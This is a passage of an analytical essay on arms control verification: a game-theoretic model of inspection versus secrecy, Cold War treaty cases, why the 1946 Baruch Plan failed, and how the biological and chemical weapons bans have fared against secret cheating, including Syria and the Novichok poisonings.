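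A few symbols are enough to state the result:

- d is the discount factor, the value a state puts on the next period relative to this one.
- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- q is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- N is what conflict is worth to the arming state once it has the weapon, and B is what it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it.
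- S is the surplus, meaning the total value of lasting peace minus what the two states would get if the deal broke down.

A deal without inspections is possible if, and only if:

d × [p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × (N − B) − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected loss, because a cheat forfeits the surplus if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the monitor notices. The monitor can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, because it would be better off without the deal if it offered more.

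A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. The first is the same inequality, with a higher q because inspectors help, and with B and S recalculated because the monitor may now punish a state that has exposed its secrets. The second condition is:

1 + d × A − k + d × [p × N + (1 − p) × C] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − d)

Here A is the value of conflict to the monitor while its inspectors have access, and C is what the arming state gets without a deal if its attempt fails. The left-hand side adds up the most each state could gain by openly breaking the agreement. The monitor could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and the arming state could expel them and start building. The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits can satisfy both states.

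An invented example shows how the conditions work. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states combined. An attempt to arm reduces the arming state's payoff by 0.2 and has a 30% chance of success in each period. Conflict is worth 5.4 to the monitor and 3.4 to the arming state, or 7 to the arming state once it has the weapon. The monitor would rather fight than let the other state arm, so without a deal the two states get 5.4 and 3.4. A deal would save them the 1.2 lost to conflict.

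The expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.3 × (7 − 3.4) − 0.2, or about 0.77. For the expected loss to be at least as large, the monitor must detect about 59% of unsuccessful attempts. If it can do that with spies and satellites, the two states don't need inspectors.

Now suppose that they cannot, and that inspections would also reveal some secrets, raising the value of conflict to 5.6 for the monitor and lowering it to 3.3 for the arming state. The surplus shrinks to 1.1 and the gain from cheating rises to about 0.80, so the monitor must detect about 72% of attempts. If spies catch half of all attempts and inspectors would raise that to 65%, the inspections are no longer good enough, though they would have been had they revealed nothing.

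Beyond a certain point, better detection no longer helps. If inspections raise the value of conflict to the monitor above about 5.74, the second condition fails and no deal is possible, even with perfect detection. In this example, a gain of about 6% for the monitor is enough to rule out inspections. (The numbers are made up, so the 6% has no significance for real inspections.)

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that periods are short, so that the monitor can respond before the arming state has got very far. The example departs somewhat from that assumption, since 30% of attempts succeed before anyone can react. If having the weapon were worth more than about 8.1 to the arming state, instead of 7, even inspectors who detected every attempt and revealed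 nothing else could not deter it. For a weapon that a state can finish quickly, the agreement has to make building it slower as well as allow inspections. The American consultants of 1946 had much the same idea when they tried to put every step from the uranium mine onwards out of national control.

In the model, a cap can also be easier to agree on than a ban, because one secret bomb changes a state's position far less when it already has a hundred than when it has none. Cheating on a limit of a hundred is therefore less tempting, so a weaker ability to detect cheating can be enough.

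### Two Cold War comparisons

Officials on both sides of the Cold War worried about this trade-off between inspection and secrecy long before anyone modeled it mathematically. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. A Soviet disarmament proposal to the United Nations in 1959 described the same problem.

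Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of negotiations between the superpowers. In each pair, a first attempt failed and a similar one later succeeded, so they can ask what had changed.

The first pair begins in 1964, when the United States proposed to freeze both sides' bombers, missiles and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. According to the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, American officials had privately decided that they could not accept them either, partly because inspectors might learn about American warheads. In 1972 the two governments agreed on limits in SALT I and checked them with satellites. (The appendix mistakenly dates SALT I to 1979.) Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of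 the missiles themselves.

That last detail is good evidence for the theory, because general goodwill between the superpowers would not explain why they chose to count missile silos. But other things had changed besides the satellites. The appendix acknowledges that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse it. The missiles had also changed. A 1962 American intelligence estimate reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so even a clear photograph might not have shown whether a rocket was a military missile or a space launcher. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets.

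The second pair concerns the talks that led to the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. As a deal began to look possible, American officials began to imagine Soviet inspectors walking around American stealth and radar plants, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. Critics inside the administration called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

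In the second round, engineers found a way to make inspections reveal less. The Soviet Union made a banned missile, the SS-20, in the same factory as a permitted one, the SS-25. The two had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. The Americans developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister and reveal almost nothing else. Even so, the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

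The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors of conventional forces in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to believe that the armed forces wanted secrecy mainly to hide their own failings.

The scanner fits the theory very well, because it made inspections less revealing and a treaty followed. The Politburo vote is more ambiguous. Coe and Vaynman treat it as a new assessment of how much inspections would reveal, but the general's assessment had stayed the same and only his influence had changed. Leaders who wanted a treaty for other reasons, such as saving money, would have had a strong incentive to decide that inspections were harmless.

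Coe and Vaynman also apply the model to the great powers between the world wars and to Iraq after 1990. Together with the Cold War, these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the rivalries, not the share of arms control failures that the trade-off explains.

A few things could ease the trade-off. Better sensors help a state monitor its rival from outside. Open societies should find it easier to make deals with each other because they have less to hide. States can also have a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether each side is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party to keep what it learns secret. Iraq had good reason not to, since the CIA reportedly used UN inspections to spy on its government.

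### Dual-use technologies

Two questions help in judging whether states can control a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. These questions are more useful than asking whether a technology is dual-use, because nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart.

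| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States agreed on limits and could check them from space. | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks. States agreed on some limits, and relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear materials. States agreed on limits with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s. Hardly any agreements limit them. |

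Nuclear technology shows why the second question matters. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs need much the same plants, so inspectors have to go inside. But these plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's civilian reactors. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

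Satellites, by contrast, became harder to regulate as their uses spread. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what each Soviet one was for. By the 1980s armies, shipping companies and surveyors all depended on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. The Soviets wanted the talks to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans insisted was civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could disclose too much sensitive information.

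The superpowers signed SALT II in 1979, during the first round of these talks, and the INF Treaty in 1987, the year the last round began. The same hostile governments could agree about missiles but not about satellites, so hostility alone cannot explain the difference. Differences between the technologies probably explain at least part of it. But Reagan also wanted missile defences, which a strict ban on weapons in space might have restricted.

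Chemicals fit the scheme less neatly. Factories use them everywhere, and a plant that makes pesticides can look a lot like one that makes nerve gas. That seems to put them in the worst cell of the table, yet the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons has extensive inspections. One can defend the scheme by arguing that military uses matter more than civilian ones, and that armies used poison chemicals for only a few purposes. This may well be right, but somebody forecasting the treaty's chances in 1980 would have had to know which uses to count.

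### New leaders and new doubts

None of these conditions explains why a treaty is easier to reach in some years than in others, because weapons usually change more slowly than relations between governments. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman looks for an explanation in domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

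Vaynman argues that states are more likely to sign agreements when they become less sure about each other. If a government is, say, 90% sure that its rival would cheat, it will not bother with a treaty. If it is 90% sure that the rival would behave, it may not need one, because informal restraint is easier. Agreements become attractive when either estimate moves towards 50%. A government that used to distrust its rival may then take a chance on a treaty, but only with strict monitoring. One that used to trust its rival will want a formal promise as insurance, but will accept light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

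New leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest can all create this sort of doubt. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noticed that Reagan was in political trouble after a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the INF Treaty possible.

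This seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, who think that verified agreements require mutual trust. But the two accounts may partly agree, because a government that goes from 90% sure of cheating to 50% has become both more uncertain and more trusting. They differ more clearly about cooperative states, since Vaynman expects growing suspicion between them to produce agreements too.

### Forecasts and explanations

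A list of conditions is useful for forecasting only if someone can apply it without already knowing the outcome. Scharre and Lamberth drew their conditions from the same cases they use to illustrate them, and they do not score each case on each condition. Their reasoning therefore risks being circular. If the main evidence that armies put a low value on gas is that they stopped using it, its low value cannot explain why they stopped.

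Their exceptions add to the problem. They call simple rules essential, but the strategic arms treaties were extremely complicated, which they explain by saying that those treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. The landmine and cluster munition bans sound simple but have complicated definitions, and they answer that the drafters cleverly put the complications in the small print. Each answer is plausible, but together they make it hard to imagine an outcome that would count against the list. Six conditions that can each be high or low allow 64 combinations, more than the 41 cases with known outcomes.

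Real forecasts are rare. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, predicted that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would probably not succeed, because states would not give up lawful weapons that were uniquely effective. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his own criteria and thought it unlikely that states would soon accept a meaningful agreement on them. Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 list of treaties contains none on autonomous weapons, so both forecasts had held up until then. This only mildly supports their criteria, because arms control is uncommon and someone who predicted failure every time would usually be right too.

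Coe and Vaynman's theory has the advantage of being easier to disprove, because it yields predictions about whether states will agree, which weapons they will limit and how they will check compliance. It also implies that rivals will reach a deal whenever they can monitor each other well enough without exposing too much, which looks false. The United States and China can photograph each other's shipyards from space, and a large warship takes years to build, yet no treaty limits the size of their navies. Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, but the interwar naval limits lapsed anyway.

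The model leaves out some likely reasons. It assumes that both states know everything, including how a conflict would turn out, except whether one of them is secretly arming. Real governments disagree about how a conflict would turn out, and one that expects to grow stronger may prefer to wait and negotiate later. So when cheating would be dangerous, safe and adequate monitoring is probably necessary for a serious agreement between rivals, but it is not sufficient.

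A necessary condition can still mislead a forecaster, because people can change whether it is met. In 1983 an expert could reasonably have concluded that the superpowers would never agree on inspections for mobile missiles. That was correct for the inspections then on offer. But late that year the Pentagon asked a weapons laboratory for ways to monitor a factory gate, and four years later the two governments signed a treaty that relied on such monitoring.

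## Whether atomic control could have succeeded in 1946

Historians disagree about why the talks of 1946 failed. Some blame decisions that American officials could have made differently, such as choosing Baruch to present the plan. Others think the United States and the Soviet Union could not have reached a deal, whoever negotiated it. If the first group is right, a better-run attempt to control another technology might succeed, but if the second is right, better diplomacy would not help much between rivals in a similar position.

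In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) wrote that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe take nearly the opposite view, calling the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one would not have saved the plan. Yet they also list many American blunders.

### Avoidable mistakes

Truman chose Baruch to reassure Congress and soon regretted it, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic energy, and made abolishing the veto over punishments a condition of the plan. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace thought the veto hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and the other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told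 the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

Wu thinks the Americans may have missed an opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans could have asked which cases those were, and so moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of the agency's powers. Wu blames Baruch for refusing to compromise, but Baruch had already resigned, so his successors must share the blame. In 1948 a US Senate committee made a good argument for keeping the veto: no great power, including the United States, would let others send its troops into action without its consent.

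Many Americans also believed in an "atomic secret", a single piece of knowledge that would let the Soviets build a bomb. Scientists explained that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was the industry, skill and money, but they changed few minds. Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote to Truman that he doubted Russia could build a bomb and that Americans had a unique genius for invention (*Papers of Harry S Truman*). The government itself published a semi-technical account of the bomb project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

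Secrecy confused American officials as well. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947.

At the same time, Congress was deciding whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States. Conservatives who backed the military on that question also tended to back its opposition to international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on winning civilian control than on analysing the international plans. The people best able to find the weaknesses in the consultants' report therefore had less time to examine it.

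Wallace made the most serious criticism, in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He thought the Soviets had only "two cards" to bargain with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The Americans had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch's plan asked the Soviets to give up both cards at the start, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, also objected that the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

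Wallace was right that this order was lopsided, but his remedy was less convincing. He wanted a treaty with a definite sequence of steps, so that the Soviets would know when the Americans had to disarm. But inspectors cannot check for a hidden bomb project without knowing about a country's uranium and laboratories, so any workable plan would have required the Soviets to reveal both quite early. Wallace also conceded that the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up, according to *WALLACE AGAIN* (1946), a newspaper report on the letter. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation that September.

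Wu more broadly criticizes American officials for spending a lot of time on what would make control effective and very little on what the Soviet Union could accept, which the consultants and Acheson's committee barely discussed. If they had discussed it more, they might have found that the Soviet Union could not accept any effective form of control.

### What a better negotiator would still have faced

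In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger conventional forces. By one historian's estimate, the Soviet project cost more in absolute terms than the American one, which suggests that Stalin did not intend to bargain the bomb away.

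Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear inspectors. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed bombing its atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the United States could have carried out an effective strike, partly because its planners did not know where the targets were. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given them much of that information. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security was about as bad as it could be, because the Americans needed to know where the plants were to be sure that nobody was cheating, and this knowledge would also have helped them destroy the Soviet programme.

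The Soviets did not expect the inspectors to be neutral, either. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought that any international control body would "in reality" probably be American. That was a reasonable guess, since the United States could then count on most of the votes in the United Nations.

It isn't clear that the United States would have carried out its own plan. It had sent most of its army home, and many officials saw the bomb as the main protection for Western Europe. Bechhoefer, whose history of the talks Wu cites, thought that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". Gregg Herken, whose book *The Winning Weapon* is the one Zaidi and Dafoe most recommend, found that Baruch's team wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromises.

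American officials also expected their monopoly to last, with estimates that ran from 5 to 25 years. Perhaps this was a mistake that better organisation could have prevented. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises an argument by the historian Vince Houghton, who thinks that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because General Groves ran it centrally, and that it lacked such centralisation against the Soviet Union. (Groves is an awkward hero for this argument, since he was the one who expected the Soviets to need twenty years.)

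No order of steps was safe for both sides, because only the United States had the bomb. Splitting the process into smaller steps would have been of limited help, because the United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, while the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its plants once it had revealed them. The Americans could have offered secrets in exchange, but Soviet spies had already stolen some of the most valuable ones.

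### How certain the failure was

These obstacles make a strong case against a deal, but they were not independent, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Suppose three obstacles blocked an agreement and each had a 1 in 5 chance of giving way. If they were independent, the chance of all three giving way would be 1 in 125. If they all rested on the same distrust and would have given way together, it would be 1 in 5. Those are still poor odds, but most people would not call such a failure overdetermined.

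Gromyko's own explanation points towards linked obstacles. About forty years later he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first half of this sounds like a fixed aim. The second half sounds like a man who refused partly because he expected the other side to refuse. (The remark appears in a book from 2009, and Gromyko had spent much of his life defending Soviet policy, so it cannot bear much weight.)

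The evidence suggests that Stalin wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, because it also promised him standing as an equal of the United States, and a treaty that barred him from the technology would have denied him that. If so, no gesture would have worked. A dramatic early gesture might have changed both governments' minds if each had refused mainly because it expected the other to refuse.

### What the Soviet records show

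Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the American side partly because historians have written much less about the Soviet one. Until the late 1980s, historians had little source material on the Soviet side. The historian David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had been working from official statements, opaque military literature and whatever the US government released about Soviet forces.

Some of Stalin's cables have since become available, and they show that the Soviet position shifted more than the public record suggests. Holloway describes them in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). On 12 October 1946 Skobel'tsyn complained to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, that the Soviet delegation looked as if it opposed verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to approve a new point in the Soviet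 proposals, calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

Someone who blames American choices could call this a missed opportunity. Stalin had accepted inspection in principle, and seven weeks later the Americans pushed their own report to a vote instead of finding out what he meant, even though they had very little to lose by asking.

Holloway is more sceptical. He thinks the cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but not that they believed an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so he needed a respectable counter-proposal. The timing supports this reading, because Molotov suggested the new point after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for leaving out control. The inspection bodies would also have been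 within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. And the cables are mostly about wording and tactics, whereas a government seriously preparing to admit inspectors would have had to decide which buildings they could enter.

Craig and Radchenko go further in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), arguing that the bomb itself pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into confrontation, because Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use it against his country and was determined to have his own. Skorobogatov, reviewing the book, found the argument compelling but warned that any single-factor explanation of the Cold War will attract criticism.

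Historians may disagree partly because they had access to different archives. Bernstein's main essay on the subject (1974) and Herken's book (1980) appeared when the American files were open and the Soviet ones were not, and both deal mainly with American decisions. Holloway and Radchenko had Soviet documents and put more weight on Stalin. Without such documents, Bernstein and Herken could not check whether the Soviets would have responded differently to a better American offer, though this does not make them wrong about Baruch.

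Recent writers tend to doubt the plan itself as well as the diplomacy. Even if Stalin had signed, the Authority would have had to deal with the abundance of uranium that Summerscales points to. Zaidi and Dafoe also think an agreement might soon have collapsed, because monitoring was difficult and either government could have changed its mind.

### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They list the changes that might have been, and call them distant counterfactuals:

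- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead, or worry far more about an arms race.
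- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Stalin's death is the easiest of these to imagine, but it might have changed less than it seems. His successors would probably have included Molotov and Beria, who was running the bomb project, and they would have faced the same American monopoly. Roosevelt, too, might not have done better than Truman if he had lived. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that he would have acted differently, but Craig and Radchenko, whom they cite, think Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with the Soviets than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

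The early 1970s offer a rough test of the third change. By then the two countries were much closer to nuclear equality, and they agreed to cap their missiles, but neither government proposed to hand its plants to an international authority. Parity seems to make some kind of deal more likely, but one that transfers plants to international control still seems unlikely.

A bargain that covered armies as well as bombs might have offered a little of the same balance in 1946. Baruch wanted general disarmament in his plan, but the final version left it out, and the Soviets then proposed it themselves. The Americans could have offered to give up bombs in step with cuts to the Red Army, but it is doubtful that Stalin would have agreed, since he relied on those troops to hold Eastern Europe. Others have suggested that the United States could have recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere in return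 for inspections, an idea that Wu reports but says nobody could prove or disprove.

Foresight is the least reliable of the five. A leader who knew that the Soviets would have a bomb by 1949 might have tried harder for an agreement, or might have attacked before then. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, by one listener's account, foresaw a war between two nuclear powers and concluded that the United States should strike first. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have led to war. Better information would have made leaders less comfortable with the status quo, but would not necessarily have moved them towards diplomacy.

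### Learning from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how people behaved during it than from how it ended.

The Baruch Plan's failure, though famous, is only modest evidence about how often such attempts succeed. Someone who thinks it equally likely that they succeed 10% of the time or 40% of the time should move from 50% to 60% confidence in the lower rate after one failure. If Stalin would have refused any offer, the plan would have failed under either rate, and its failure should not change that person's confidence at all. A pessimist who insists that the plan never had a chance should therefore treat its failure as weak evidence about other attempts.

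The process offers lessons whichever side is right. A very radical proposal can become official policy within a year if the technology is spectacular enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the idea got as far as it did. But much of its support came from people who backed it for tactical reasons, or only on terms that required the United States to give up nothing. A coalition may need such people to win over a legislature, but it should expect to lose them once the other side asks for concessions.

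Planning also started too late. Stimson set out the problem clearly in April 1945, but officials gave it little serious thought until after Hiroshima, partly because they were still fighting the war. By the time the consultants had a detailed plan, the Soviet crash programme was seven months old. Earlier work might not have produced a treaty, but it would have given the scientists time to test ideas like denatured fuel before a plan depended on them.

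Before negotiating, a government should weigh the harm that talks can do even if they fail. They can reveal secrets, raise public hopes and then disappoint them, and offend allies. Byrnes upset both Britain and France when he bargained directly with Moscow in December 1945. These risks help to explain why each government cared so much about making the other look responsible for the breakdown, though they were not a good reason to refuse to talk in 1946.

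Further Soviet documents could settle some of the remaining questions, especially instructions about what inspectors would be allowed to see. If Stalin asked Beria which sites the country could safely open, or authorised Gromyko to trade inspections for an earlier halt to American bomb-making, the Americans probably did miss an opportunity in November 1946. If the files contain orders to keep the offer vague and stall while the bomb project went ahead, the case for a missed opportunity would be very weak. Records of how the project's managers regarded the talks would also help, since a government that expected a treaty might have had some plan for stopping the project.

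The American files can show whether Truman's advisers ever agreed on the conditions for handing over the last bomb. Wu found that the United States never defined those conditions in the negotiations. If the files contain no private definition either, Stalin was right to doubt the offer, whatever his own intentions were.

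## Whether bans survive secret cheating

The American consultants of 1946 rejected a simple ban on atomic bombs because they expected secret cheating. Governments have since banned other weapons, and somebody has cheated. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, while the 1993 ban on chemical weapons has a permanent inspectorate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council imposed disarmament on a defeated Iraq and sent inspectors to carry it out. These cases give some idea of what inspectors can achieve and whether a ban is worth keeping after somebody breaks it.

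### Biological weapons, with no inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, states may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes, or weapons to deliver them. They may keep the same germs for vaccines and other peaceful or protective work, in amounts that the work justifies. So the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner means to do with it. Uranium plants posed the same problem in 1946, but they are big and therefore easier to spot than a biological laboratory, which can be small and look like thousands of others.

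The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, mainly because the Soviet Union would not admit any and Western governments preferred a treaty without inspections to no treaty. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, on advice that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Only Russia has complained to the Council, in 2022, over a debunked claim about biological weapons in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

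The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and it ran for about twenty years after the signing.

Outsiders got one good clue in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The American government suspected the real cause, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme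 in 1992 and ordered an end to it. He also agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped.

The lack of inspectors also hurt the honest side. By several accounts, Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had closed its programme, and the Americans had no agreed way to prove it. Similar suspicions persist. The Washington Times (2025) reported the US State Department's concerns about biological research in Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, and the treaty still provides no inspectors to investigate such concerns.

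Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials complained that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Where legal and illegal work look alike, the same inspections can be both too weak and too revealing, as the transparency-security trade-off predicts. The worry about secrets was probably sincere, because newspapers revealed that September that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects that some experts thought came close to breaking the treaty. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but they did not have to say so once the United States had rejected it.

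Serious talks resumed only after a 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December.

That percentage makes a deal look closer than it is. The group works by consensus, and agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegations that accepted wording in informal meetings and then refused it in the formal session. Iran and Russia have objected to the draft, and the United States has questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep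 Up* (2026) also lists a dispute over export controls, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

Even complete success in December would not start any inspections. The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, and outline what further discussions of verification might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead, although it bans only the use of biological weapons and not their possession.

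### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from making, holding or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, checks compliance.

- Declarations. Each state reports any chemical weapons and weapons plants that it has, as well as civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals.
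- Routine inspections. Inspectors watched states destroy their declared weapons, and they still visit a selection of the civilian factories.
- Challenge inspections. Any member can demand a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory. The host may cover up sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see, but it has no right to turn them away.

The first two have worked well. States declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. The OPCW (2024) now says it is in a "post-destruction phase". Some of this would have happened anyway, since Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy its older chemical weapons. But the treaty covered the rest of the American stock, and it let each side watch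 the other destroy its weapons.

No government has publicly demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that inspectors would find nothing and so clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The United States also weakened these inspections at the start by passing a law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

### Syria's false declaration

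Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. All the declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them under OPCW supervision.

The declaration was incomplete, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Inspectors doubted the declaration from early on and raised 26 issues with it, 19 of which were still open after 11 years (OPCW, 2024). In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW. By January 2026 its investigators had named those responsible for seven chemical attacks in Syria, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

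Inspectors found the missing weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. More than 100 sites besides the declared 26 may have played a part in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, and in early November they identified more suspected weapons equipment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Syria has regained its rights at the OPCW, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

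The inspectors could tell that something was missing, but they could not find it while the government that had hidden it controlled where they went. They did at least refuse to certify the declaration as complete.

### Poisonings and tear gas

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, and Russia never declared them. In 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who later came into contact with the poison, died. OPCW laboratories confirmed what the substance was, but not who had used it. They also found a Novichok-family nerve agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after he fell ill in 2020. The British government blames Russia for both attacks. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference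 of the States Parties* adds that Russia "highly likely" killed Navalny in 2024 with another poison, epibatidine. Russia denies these accusations.

Poisonings like these need only tiny quantities, which routine factory inspections would probably miss. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants OPCW inspections at suspect sites in Russia, and penalties if Russia refuses.

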